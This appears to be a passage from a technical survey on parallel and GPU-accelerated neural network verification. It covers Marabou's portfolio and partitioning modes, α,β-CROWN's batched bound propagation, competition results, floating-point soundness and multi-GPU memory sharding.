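Marabou 2.0 also has a portfolio mode. As in König's portfolios, all workers work on the same query until one has an answer, but here they differ only in their random seed. The seed matters because Marabou's current search procedure, DeepSoI, is partly random. DeepSoI, described in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), measures a candidate solution's total violation of the ReLU constraints. It then flips the assumed phase of a randomly chosen neuron and minimises the violation again. It always accepts a flip that reduces the violation and sometimes accepts one that increases it, to avoid getting stuck. If the total reaches zero, the candidate is a counterexample.

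Random search alone cannot realistically prove that a property holds, so DeepSoI runs inside an ordinary branch-and-bound search. The random seed can still affect how long a proof takes, because Marabou chooses the next neuron to split based on changes measured during the random search.

A portfolio works best when running times vary widely. Suppose one seed in ten leads to an answer in 10 seconds and the others take 1,000 seconds. With 64 workers, the chance that all the seeds are slow is about 0.1%, so the answer almost certainly arrives in 10 seconds. But if every seed takes between 900 and 1,000 seconds, 64 workers still need at least 900, because a portfolio can't be faster than its fastest member. A good partition can finish sooner than any of those runs.

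Running a small portfolio in parallel gave a modest gain. On 990 queries, the best single configuration of DeepSoI solved 730 within an hour, and two configurations running in parallel solved 742. The two configurations used different methods to choose which neurons to split, so the experiment does not measure the effect of random seeds alone.

Better evidence on the choice between portfolios and partitioning comes from SMT solvers, which decide whether formulas that combine logic and arithmetic have a solution. In *Partitioning Strategies for Distributed SMT Solving*, Wilson, Noetzli and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on 214 difficult formulas, calculating the parallel times from separately timed runs. A portfolio of reshuffled copies of the formula did better below 32 cores, and partitioning did better with larger numbers of cores. Using half the cores for each was better than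 a pure portfolio even with few cores. With 256 cores, their best combination improved on a single solver by 34%, on a score that counts each timeout as twice the time limit. Partitioning may overtake portfolios at a different number of cores for neural network queries, but the reasons are the same.

Marabou has used both approaches in the annual verification competition. In 2021, some of its processors passed the query to a mixed integer programming solver while the others ran Marabou's own search, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). Marabou later switched to Split-and-Conquer on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. With this setup, it came second in 2023 and third in 2024, as Brix, Bak and colleagues report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and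 *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

The organisers let each team choose among machines of equal cost, so these rankings also give some evidence about hardware. In 2023, Marabou solved 594 queries and α,β-CROWN, which bounds subproblems in batches on a GPU, solved 721. Wu and colleagues note that the gap was especially large for bigger networks. Marabou did not take part in 2025. That year, Kaulen and colleagues ranked PyRAT, which ran on the same type of 64-processor machine, third behind two verifiers that used GPUs.

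### Why 64 cores rarely give a speedup of 64

Suppose Marabou divides a query into 64 parts for 64 cores. Of these parts, 63 take 10 seconds each and one takes 370 seconds, so a single core would need 1,000 seconds for all of them. With 64 cores, the answer takes 370 seconds, a speedup of only 2.7, because 63 cores are idle for the last 360 seconds.

Splitting the hard part again raises the speedup to about 10 if the work divides evenly. With Marabou's time limits for ACAS Xu, the hard part times out after 30 seconds, and Marabou splits it into four parts that would take 92.5 seconds each. These time out after another 45 seconds, and Marabou splits them into 16 parts, which finish in about 23 seconds each. The total is 30 + 45 + 23 = 98 seconds. This estimate is optimistic, because Wu and colleagues observed that many splits produce a part that takes about as long as the original problem,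 or longer.

Uneven parts especially slow down verifiers that work in rounds, because every worker has to wait for the slowest one. VeriStable, the verifier described in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), therefore tries to keep the parts in each round roughly equal in difficulty. Wilson and colleagues instead create many more parts than there are cores, so a core that finishes an easy part can start on another.

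Workers can also duplicate each other's work. The small network in the first section needed only three leaves, because the bound at node A covered both phases of the second neuron. If the query were divided in advance among four processors, one for each combination of phases, two of them would each have to prove node A. The solver in *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (Shapiro, Lerner and Bjørner, 2026) avoids some of this duplication by recording which split conditions each proof relied on. If a proof did not use the most recent split, it also covers the other half of that split, and the solver stops any worker searching that half. Conflict clauses, which a later section explains, serve a similar purpose in neural network verification.

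When there are fewer open parts than workers, the solver built by Shapiro and colleagues assigns several workers with different seeds to the same part. This creates a small portfolio inside the partition, so the spare workers may still help. But coordinating workers adds overhead. On 5,000 problems in linear integer arithmetic, 16 workers solved more problems than configurations with fewer workers only when the time limit exceeded 73 seconds.

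Some steps cannot run in parallel at all. If a fraction s of the sequential running time is serial, the speedup from p processors is at most

1 / (s + (1 − s) / p)

By Amdahl's law, the part of a computation that can't be divided among processors limits the speedup. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT needed roughly six seconds to start up. If a query takes 120 seconds in total, a six-second start-up is 5% of the time. With 64 processors, the remaining 114 seconds shrink to 1.8, but the total is still 7.8 seconds, a speedup of about 15. Even with unlimited processors, the speedup couldn't exceed 20, because the start-up would still take six seconds.

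### Speedups greater than the number of cores

For violated properties, the speedup can exceed the number of cores. On the TinyTaxiNet network with 128 inputs, sequential Marabou found 23 counterexamples in 3,423 seconds. The eight-core version with neuron splitting also found 23, but took 63 seconds, so it was 54 times as fast.

The order of the search can explain such a result. Suppose one half of a query contains no counterexample and takes 1,000 seconds to prove, while the other half contains one that the solver finds in 10 seconds. A single core that starts with the half without a counterexample needs 1,010 seconds. Two cores that each take one half need 10 seconds, so they are 101 times as fast. If the single core had started with the half that contains the counterexample, the second core would have saved no time.

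One core could get most of the same benefit by switching between the parts at short intervals. In the TinyTaxiNet case, one core would take about 8 × 63 = 504 seconds to do the work of all eight, which is still nearly seven times as fast as the sequential run. The extra processors therefore account for at most a factor of eight in the speedup, and the rest comes from better choices about where to search. Proofs benefit much less from a lucky search order, because the verifier has to finish every part.

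### Running many queries at once

If there are many queries rather than one, the simplest approach is to give each processor a different query. The processors then don't have to split queries or exchange data, so the number of queries solved per hour grows almost in proportion to the number of processors. The 42 proofs of property 3 took 18,254 seconds on one core. Distributed evenly over eight cores, they would take about 2,300 seconds, less than half the 4,900 seconds Marabou needed when it used all eight cores for each proof.

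Processors in the same machine share some resources, however. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes experiments that ran one query per core on 16 cores. On a machine with 20 cores, a verifier based on the commercial solver Gurobi took much less time per query when four cores were busy than when 16 were, even though each query used a single thread. Timings from a heavily loaded machine are therefore not directly comparable with those from a lightly loaded one.

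If each query runs on a single processor, the whole batch also takes at least as long as its longest query. The 166 queries that Reluplex finished in 2017 took about 243 hours in total, which would be less than four hours if 64 processors could share the work evenly. But property 6 alone took 50 hours, so the batch would have taken at least that long with one query per processor. Splitting is most useful for a long query like this, once the other processors have no queries left to run.

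## α,β-CROWN: running the search in batches on a GPU

Marabou's workers search independently, but the thousands of arithmetic units in a graphics processor (GPU) carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. A verifier can use a GPU well only if bounding a subproblem consists mostly of such operations. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition in 2021, 2025 and 2026, computes its bounds this way.

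### Why linear programming suits GPUs badly

Until about 2020, most branch-and-bound verifiers used linear programming (LP) to bound each subproblem. Each linear program has variables for every neuron and replaces each unstable ReLU with three inequalities. The neuron's output must be at least 0, at least its input, and at most the straight line from the first section. The solver then finds the smallest margin that these inequalities allow.

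The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from one corner of the allowed region to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. Each step depends on the one before, and different subproblems need different numbers of steps, so there is little work that a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units can do in unison.

While developing Clip-and-Verify, Zhou and colleagues compared their GPU procedure for tightening neuron limits with the commercial LP solver Gurobi. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when limited to ten simplex steps, while the GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds, about 880 times less. Both had a mean error below 0.001.

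A GPU can solve these linear programs by other methods, such as Lagrangian decomposition, which handles each layer separately and adjusts the results until those for neighbouring layers match. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that this method typically needs hundreds of iterations for one subproblem. Bound propagation gives a valid bound after a single pass.

### The backward pass of CROWN

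CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin by which a property holds. For the small network in the first section and the property f ≤ 2.5, the margin is

m = 2.5 − ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2)

The calculation starts at the output, where the two hidden neurons have the weights (−1, −1). CROWN first replaces each ReLU with a straight line. A neuron with a negative weight needs a line above the ReLU function, because overestimating its output can only lower the margin. A neuron with a positive weight needs a line below it. Here both weights are negative and the line is 0.5y + 1, so

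m ≥ 0.5 − 0.5·y1 − 0.5·y2

CROWN then multiplies the weights by the layer's weight matrix, which expresses the bound in terms of the previous layer. The matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the weights (−0.5, −0.5) become (−1, 0) and the bound becomes m ≥ 0.5 − x1. The smallest value of 0.5 − x1 over the box is −0.5, at x1 = 1. This is equivalent to f ≤ 3, which was too weak to prove the property.

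In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the two steps for every layer:

A_prev = (A · D) · W

A is the row of weights on a layer's outputs, D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the lines, and W is the layer's weight matrix. CROWN also tracks the constants. The lines depend on each neuron's limits l and u. CROWN computes these limits layer by layer, starting with the first, by running the same pass from each neuron instead of from the output.

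Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication, which is also what GPUs do when they train or run a neural network. α,β-CROWN can therefore use PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

### Adjustable slopes: α

The line above an unstable ReLU is fixed, but CROWN has a choice for the line below it:

ReLU(y) ≥ α·y, for any α between 0 and 1

The best slope depends on the property. For the property f ≥ x1 on the same small network, the margin is ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2) − x1. Both neurons now have positive weights and need lower lines. If they use the same slope α, the bound is α·(y1 + y2) − x1, which equals (2α − 1)·x1 because y1 + y2 = 2·x1. Its smallest value over the box is −|2α − 1|. This is −1 when α is 0 or 1, which is too low to prove the property, but α = 0.5 gives 0, which is the exact minimum and proves it. For the property f ≥ 0, the best choice is α = 0.

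Xu and colleagues found good slopes on the GPU by gradient ascent, the method that training uses to adjust a network's weights. PyTorch calculates how the bound changes with each slope α, and the verifier moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps. Xu and colleagues took 100 steps for the original query and up to ten for each subproblem.

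The optimised bound can be tighter than the LP bound. An LP solver treats the limits l and u of the inner neurons as fixed. In CROWN these limits depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so gradient ascent can improve them together with the final bound.

### Split conditions inside the bound: β

Splitting a neuron gives CROWN an exact formula for it, but plain CROWN does not use the condition under which that formula holds. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neurons that both receive the same input x, between −1 and 1. The output, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), is always 0, and the property to verify is that it is never negative.

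In one of the four phase combinations, the first neuron is inactive and the second is active. The output formula is then −x, and CROWN computes a lower bound of −1, at x = 1. But the first neuron is inactive only if x ≤ 0, so x = 1 does not belong to this subproblem. No neurons remain to split, so the verifier cannot improve the bound by splitting further. To keep the search complete, Xu and colleagues passed such cases to an LP solver, which takes conditions such as x ≤ 0 into account.

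β-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, makes the LP solver unnecessary. It adds a term for each split neuron to the expression that it minimises:

β · s · z, with β ≥ 0

Here z is the value that the neuron receives, and s is +1 if the split makes the neuron inactive and −1 if active. In the example, the condition x ≤ 0 adds β·x, so the expression becomes −x + β·x. With β = 1 this is 0 for every x, which proves the subproblem.

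Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. Inputs in the subproblem satisfy s·z ≤ 0, so the extra term is zero or negative for them and never raises the expression. The expression's minimum over the whole box is therefore no higher than the true minimum within the subproblem. A poor choice of β only makes the bound looser. With a negative β, the extra term could be positive and this argument would fail.

In the backward pass, the change is one addition per layer:

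A_prev = (A · D + β · S) · W

S is a diagonal matrix that holds s for each split neuron and 0 for all others. For a box with centre x0 and radius ε, the final bound is

max over β ≥ 0 of: (a + Pβ)·x0 − ε·‖a + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + c

The vector a and the constant c are what CROWN would compute without split conditions, and P and q describe how β changes them. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. The verifier improves α and β together by gradient ascent.

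Some subproblems contain no inputs because their conditions contradict each other. Suppose one split requires x + 0.1 ≤ 0 and another requires x ≥ 0. With the same β for both, the extra terms are β·(x + 0.1) − β·x = 0.1·β, so the bound rises without limit as β grows. The verifier discards the subproblem once the bound passes zero. If it stops the ascent early, it can miss such a contradiction. The search then takes longer but remains sound.

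Wang and colleagues proved that the best α and β give exactly the bound an LP solver would find using the same intermediate-layer bounds. They also proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete.

### Bounding thousands of subproblems in one pass

All subproblems of a query share the same network and differ only in their split conditions, slopes, multipliers and some of their neuron limits. A verifier can therefore stack the rows A of many subproblems into one matrix. Each row has its own D, β and S, but the GPU multiplies all the rows by the same W in one operation.

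In each round of branch and bound, the verifier splits n open subproblems instead of one and bounds all 2n parts in a single batch.

GPU memory limits n. On an Nvidia RTX 3090 with 24 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues used n = 4,096 for some small image classifiers, 1,024 for others, and only 8 for a residual network. A later section covers verifiers that split the memory load across several GPUs.

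The batch also takes time to fill. Even if both halves of every split remain unresolved, the search needs ten rounds to reach 1,024 subproblems. Queries that need only a few dozen subproblems never use most of the GPU's capacity.

To save time, Wang and colleagues computed the limits of the inner neurons only once, for the original query. In later rounds they updated only the limits of the neurons they had split. This makes each bound looser but lets the verifier get through many more subproblems, and it worked better for most of their networks.

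GPUPoly, a GPU verifier by Christoph Müller and colleagues, computes bounds much like CROWN's, but its developers wrote the GPU code by hand in CUDA C++ instead of relying on a machine learning library. Xu and colleagues point out that adapting this code takes manual work and that it does not supply the gradients needed to optimise α. GPUPoly also has no branch and bound, so it is an incomplete verifier. Its advantage is careful rounding, which matters for the reliability of proofs.

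### Measured speedups

Xu and colleagues tested their method on three image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, have between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLU neurons. For each query, the verifier must determine whether a small change to an image can make the network score one particular wrong label above the correct one. The GPU was an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, and every method had one CPU core and a time limit of one hour.

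The table shows average times in seconds. BaBSR is a branch-and-bound verifier that uses linear programming. Xu and colleagues used its rule for choosing splits in their own verifier.

| Queries | BaBSR (LP) | Batches, fixed slopes | Optimised slopes, no batches | Optimised slopes and batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
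| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

Batching alone was slightly slower than linear programming because fixed slopes give such loose bounds that the GPU processes many subproblems without resolving them. Once the slopes are good, batching makes the search two to nine times as fast. This speedup is far smaller than the batch sizes of 200 to 400, probably because computing a single bound already uses part of the GPU's capacity.

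The complete method was 4.5 to 44 times as fast as BaBSR. The fairest comparison is with GNN-online, the best LP-based verifier at the time, which uses a trained network to choose its splits. Xu and colleagues report that their method was about 10 times as fast as GNN-online on Base, 4 times on Wide and 20 times on Deep. Only part of the speedup comes from the GPU, since the method still clearly beat BaBSR and was competitive with GNN-online when run on a single CPU core.

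On the hard Base queries, the GPU verifier examined over 50 times as many subproblems as BaBSR but finished in less than a quarter of the time. It averaged 96,755 subproblems per query at about 0.007 seconds each, compared with 1,843 at about 1.6 seconds each for BaBSR.

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 queries for each of the same three networks, again with a one-hour limit. It averaged 118 seconds on Base, 78 on Wide and 5.7 on Deep, compared with 2,368, 2,871 and 2,751 seconds for BaBSR, making it about 20, 37 and 480 times faster. The "up to three orders of magnitude" in their abstract refers to the largest differences in their plot of the share of queries solved against time.

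BaBSR timed out on 36% to 49% of the queries, so its true average time is higher than reported, and the comparison understates β-CROWN's advantage. Other differences favored β-CROWN. Wang and colleagues took the baseline times from earlier publications, which used different machines, and their own RTX 3090 was a newer GPU. They also used a better rule for choosing splits, which calculates actual bounds for a few promising neurons and picks the best. With BaBSR's rule, β-CROWN took 226 seconds on Base instead of 118.

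Subproblem counts, unlike running times, do not depend on the hardware. On the Deep network, the method of Xu and colleagues needed 2,455 subproblems per query, and β-CROWN with the same branching rule needed 205. Taking the split conditions into account therefore reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 12 on this network.

Fast splitting can also verify more images than much tighter bounds. On a digit classifier with ε = 0.3, CROWN without splitting proved robustness for 1% of 200 test images. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds than linear programming, reached 43.4% but needed more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN reached 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. No verifier could have exceeded 76.5%, because the network misclassified the other images or an attack found counterexamples for them.

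### When fewer subproblems take more time

β-CROWN keeps most inner limits from the start of the search, so its bounds deep in the tree are looser than they need to be. Clip-and-Verify, which became part of α,β-CROWN in 2025, tightens the inner limits without repeating the full calculation. It has two variants.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs. In the small network, the straight-line bound f ≤ x1 + 2 already proves f ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain. In this smaller box, both neurons receive values between −0.5 and 2, so the line above each ReLU becomes 0.8y + 0.4. The new bound is f ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. This proves the query after two bounds, whereas input splitting alone needed five.

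Complete clipping computes the limits of each selected neuron over the part of the box that satisfies the linear conditions, without replacing that part with another box. With a single condition, this means choosing one multiplier, much like β, and the GPU finds its exact best value by sorting a list of candidates. With several conditions, it adjusts the multipliers one at a time. The limits are tighter than with relaxed clipping, but each selected neuron needs its own calculation.

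Zhou and colleagues compared the variants on three competition benchmarks. LSNC concerns the stability of neural controllers, and NN4Sys contains networks for databases and video streaming. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties they proved. The relaxed clipping figures are for the version that splits a box first and then clips each half.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
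|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always gave the smallest tree, but it was the fastest method only on LSNC, where it needed about one-twelfth as many subproblems as relaxed clipping and took 14% less time. On NN4Sys it removed only another 7% of the subproblems and took 2.4 times as long. Both results follow from the formula in the first section, because a smaller tree saves time only if the number of subproblems falls by a larger factor than the time per subproblem rises.

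On the hardest queries, the extra work clearly reduced the total running time. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, with a time limit of three days. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish. With relaxed clipping it took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and with complete clipping it took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. When the region of starting states was larger, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

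### Comparing verifiers on machines of equal cost

Most of these speedups compare a verifier with a GPU to one without, and a GPU costs money. The annual competition removes this advantage by offering cloud machines of equal cost. As Kaulen and colleagues describe for 2025, each team could choose one of three:

- 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no GPU
- 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and an Nvidia A10G GPU with 24 GB
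- 8 virtual processors, 61 GB of memory and an older Nvidia V100 GPU with 16 GB

A verifier earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. Timeouts and "unknown" scored zero. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark received 100. An answer after one second earned as much as one just before the time limit, so the ranking measures how much a verifier can solve within the limit but is a poor measure of how quickly it solves easy queries.

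The table shows the 2025 results and the 2026 places that Ladner and colleagues report. Every team that chose a GPU machine took the one with the A10G.

| Verifier | Machine in 2025 | Place and score in 2025 | Machine in 2026 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 1 (1,566.9) | GPU | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 2 (1,430.2) | GPU | 4 |
| PyRAT | CPU | 3 (1,228.4) | GPU | 3 |
| CORA | GPU | 4 (987.2) | GPU | 6 |
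| NNV | GPU | 5 (796.4) | GPU | 5 |
| nnenum | CPU | 6 (740.3) | CPU | 11 |
| SobolBox | CPU | 7 (593.3) | CPU | 12 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | GPU | 2 |

In 2025, PyRAT ran without a GPU and finished ahead of two verifiers on GPU machines, so a GPU was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. One of those two, NNV, used its GPU for only one of its methods, which gives probabilistic guarantees.

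By July 2026, GPU use had grown to ten of the 13 entries, including PyRAT. GPU entries took the first eight places, but also last place. SuperSimple, the verifier without splitting, was the best CPU entry, in ninth place. The teams also changed their algorithms between the two rounds, so the rankings don't isolate the effect of hardware. NeuralSAT's drop from second to fourth may have more to do with its many incorrect results in 2026 than with hardware.

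### Rounding errors and false proofs

Most proofs that a verifier's bounds are sound assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 1. A computer working in double precision gets 0 if it adds first, because it rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, but gets 1 if it subtracts first. In single precision, which verifiers often use on GPUs because it is faster, the same error can occur with a number as small as 2^24 (about 17 million).

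Rounding can cause errors in two places. The verifier may round while it computes a bound, so that a bound slightly below zero appears slightly above it. The network also rounds when it runs, so its real outputs differ a little from those of the exact function the verifier analysed. They can also differ between machines. *TAO* (2025) lists several causes, including the order in which a GPU adds numbers and the way its software merges operations.

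Rounding errors have produced false proofs in practice. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), Jia and Rinard were the first to show this for complete verifiers. They searched for inputs whose distance from the decision boundary is almost exactly ε, where a tiny rounding error determines whether a counterexample lies inside the permitted region.

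Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic are a problem mainly in such borderline cases. The verifier produces a false proof only if it computes a bound above zero for a subproblem that contains a counterexample. The exact bound for that subproblem is at least as far below zero as the violation, and usually further because bounds are loose, so the rounding error has to be larger than that distance. Ordinary rounding errors are therefore unlikely to hide a violation with a clear margin, unless the network adds and subtracts very large numbers.

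In 2025, the competition's organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with exact checking and one that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 0.000001. Accepting more counterexamples meant that more answers of "property holds" counted as wrong. Wrong answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV, which swapped places with nnenum in the ranking. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers in either set.

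Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance of this kind changes the question, because a property can hold exactly and still fail once the conditions are relaxed a little. Two contradictory answers could then both be correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the original conditions exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that found it still earns full points, but the organisers do not penalise verifiers that reported a proof on the basis of that counterexample.

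SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2025 competition, tests for false proofs more directly. Every property in it is violated, but its designers hid the counterexamples so that standard attacks rarely find them. Any reported proof is therefore wrong and probably indicates a bug. The benchmark does not distinguish rounding errors from programming errors, and a verifier that passes may still fail on other networks. The α,β-CROWN team also created the benchmark, so the fact that α,β-CROWN reports no false proofs on it is weaker evidence than the same result on an outsider's test would be.

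One remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding can make a bound looser but never false. GPUPoly does this on a GPU, and PyRAT's developers also describe their verifier as sound under floating-point arithmetic. To cover the network's own rounding as well, a verifier has to allow for an error in each operation the network performs. DeepPoly, which GPUPoly extends, makes this allowance. α,β-CROWN can switch from single to double precision, which makes rounding errors much smaller but does not rule them out.

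A stricter approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including all its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general program verifiers on 912 such tasks. In the basic configuration, ESBMC settled only 162 tasks, all correctly, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled 371 correctly but got 121 wrong. This approach is still far too slow to replace GPU verifiers on networks of the size used in the competition.

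Verifiers could also record their proofs so that a separate program can check them. For branch and bound, the record would list the leaves of the tree with the values of α and β that prove each one. The checker would not have to search or optimise, so it could use slower, exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition.

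## Spreading a verifier over two GPUs: the memory limit

The memory of a single GPU limits how many subproblems α,β-CROWN can bound at once. Developers who train large models get around a similar limit by spreading each model over several GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of these developers' methods to α,β-CROWN to reduce the memory each GPU needs, not to answer queries faster.

### What has to fit in memory

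A GPU stores the weights only once, regardless of batch size. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons has about a billion weights, which take up about 4 GB at four bytes each. Few benchmark networks come close to this size. The largest one in the 2026 competition needs only about 0.55 GB for its weights.

The relaxation matrices, which are the matrices A in CROWN's backward pass, can be as large as the weight matrices. When CROWN computes the limits of a layer with h neurons, A has h rows, one for each neuron. If the previous layer also has h neurons, A has h columns.

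Each subproblem has its own α values (the adjustable slopes), so the memory they need grows with the batch.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak memory of plain CROWN, which has no α values, for a network with d layers of h neurons each. Every weight matrix then contains h² numbers. If C is the number of relaxation matrices in memory at the same time, one GPU has to hold about

(d + C)·h²

numbers. With four layers and one relaxation matrix, this is 5h².

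### Tensor parallelism: splitting the matrices

Tensor parallelism gives each GPU some of the neurons in a layer, along with their weights and their share of the relaxation matrices. To compute a bound for the small network from the first section on two GPUs, one GPU stores the weights (1, 1) of the first hidden neuron, and the other stores the weights (1, −1) of the second. For the property f ≤ 2.5, CROWN's backward pass reaches each neuron with a weight of −0.5. The first GPU multiplies this by its own weights and gets (−0.5, −0.5), while the second gets (−0.5, 0.5). They add their results to get (−1, 0), which is what a single GPU would have computed.

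With P GPUs, the estimated peak on each falls to (d + C)·h² / P, or 2.5h² in the example with two GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured almost exactly this reduction on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The peak fell from 26,826 MB on one GPU to 13,513 MB on each of two. The network would also fit on one of their 48 GB Nvidia A40 GPUs, but not on the competition's 24 GB GPU.

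For neurons inside a group of split layers, computing the limits l and u with CROWN would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin avoid this by using interval arithmetic for these neurons instead. Interval arithmetic is exact in the first layer but gives looser bounds in deeper networks.

They compared the resulting bounds with those from a single GPU on three digit classifiers from the 2022 competition, which have 256 neurons per layer. On the two-layer network, the bounds differed by less than one ten-millionth. The lower bound was up to 5.6 below the single-GPU bound on the four-layer network and up to 792 below it on the six-layer network. The bounds remained sound, but a lower bound that has dropped by 792 can prove robustness only if the single-GPU bound was above 792. A verifier with such loose bounds would also have to split far more often, so verification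 could take much longer despite the memory saved.

### Sharding: assembling one layer at a time

Fully sharded data parallelism, or sharding for short, divides only the storage of the weights. Each of the two GPUs keeps half of every weight matrix. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the GPUs exchange their halves so that both have the full matrix. Each does the whole calculation for that layer, then deletes the half it received.

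At any moment, a GPU therefore holds its share of all the weights, one complete weight matrix and the undivided relaxation matrices:

h²·(d/P + 1 + C)

With d = 4, C = 1 and P = 2, this is h²·(2 + 1 + 1) = 4h², which is 20% less than the 5h² needed on a single GPU. Adding more GPUs helps less and less. Four would need 3h² each, and no number of GPUs could reduce this below 2h², because each must still hold a complete weight matrix and a relaxation matrix.

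In return, sharding does not change the bounds. Each GPU performs the same operations in the same order as a single GPU would, so even the rounding errors are the same. In all eight comparisons, on networks with two to six layers, the difference in the bounds was exactly zero. Sharding was also easier to add to the verifier, taking about 100 lines of code compared with about 500 for tensor parallelism.

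Vorobyov and Ilyushin also considered pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. They rejected it because CROWN's backward pass runs through all the layers, and they expected the overhead of sending weight matrices between GPUs to outweigh the benefit.

The table shows the measured peak memory with sharding. The first three networks are wide test networks, and their figures are for computing CROWN bounds without splitting. The others come from the competition, and their figures are for running α,β-CROWN's full procedure.

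| Network | Batch size | One GPU (MB) | Each of two GPUs (MB) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | – | 3,800 | 2,527 | −34% |
| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | – | 14,759 | 9,782 | −34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | – | 16,726 | 10,232 | −39% |
| Digit classifier, 6 layers of 256 | 512 | 211.7 | 215.7 | +2% |
| Digit classifier, 6 layers of 256 | 4,096 | 1,537.3 | 1,541.4 | +0.3% |
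| Medium CIFAR-100 classifier | 64 | 960 | 930 | −3% |
| Large CIFAR-100 classifier | 64 | 4,610.6 | 4,641.5 | +0.7% |

On the wide networks, sharding saved more memory than the formula predicts, and dividing the weights probably doesn't explain the difference. In the network with four layers of 4,096 neurons, each weight matrix takes up about 67 MB, and all four take up at most 268 MB. Storing half of them elsewhere can therefore save at most 134 MB, but the measured peak fell by 1,273 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to other memory that the single-GPU version uses and the sharded version partly avoids, such as auxiliary buffers that the software allocates while preparing the network. If they are right, better memory management might give a single GPU much of the same saving.

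### Why sharding saves almost nothing during the search

In branch and bound, the weights are often a tiny part of the total memory. The digit classifier in the table has about 1.5 MB of weights and, at the larger batch size, about 1.5 GB of α values. Sharding the weights saves less than 1 MB here, and exchanging them added about 4 MB. The result was similar for the large CIFAR-100 classifier, which has about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of α values.

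The batch size explains the imbalance. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin increased it from 512 to 4,096 subproblems, peak memory use on one GPU rose from 212 to 1,537 MB, although the weights stayed the same. The large batches that make the search efficient on a GPU therefore also make the α values the main use of memory.

A verifier can reduce this memory on a single GPU. Smaller batches need fewer α values, but the search then takes more rounds. auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built, also has a setting that lets neurons share slopes, which its *Bound Options* describes as a way to save memory on very large models. Suppose the verifier optimises the limits of 256 neurons in one layer, and each limit depends on the slopes of 256 neurons in the layer before. Separate slopes for every limit would require 256 × 256 = 65,536 values per subproblem, while a shared set requires 256. Sharing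 makes the bounds slightly looser, but they remain sound.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the α values among GPUs. Their tests show that sharding works with the full verifier, including on a small transformer after they fixed three incompatibilities. The test on the large CIFAR-100 classifier is weaker evidence, because the initial bounds proved the property and the search never started.

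### A false 27-fold advantage

In early runs, sharding appeared to have a 27-fold advantage over a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to two features of the single-GPU version, which enlarged its batches automatically and discarded some subproblems in the middle of a round. They had switched off both features in the sharded version because the GPUs have to stay in step when they exchange weights. As a result, the two versions processed different numbers of subproblems.

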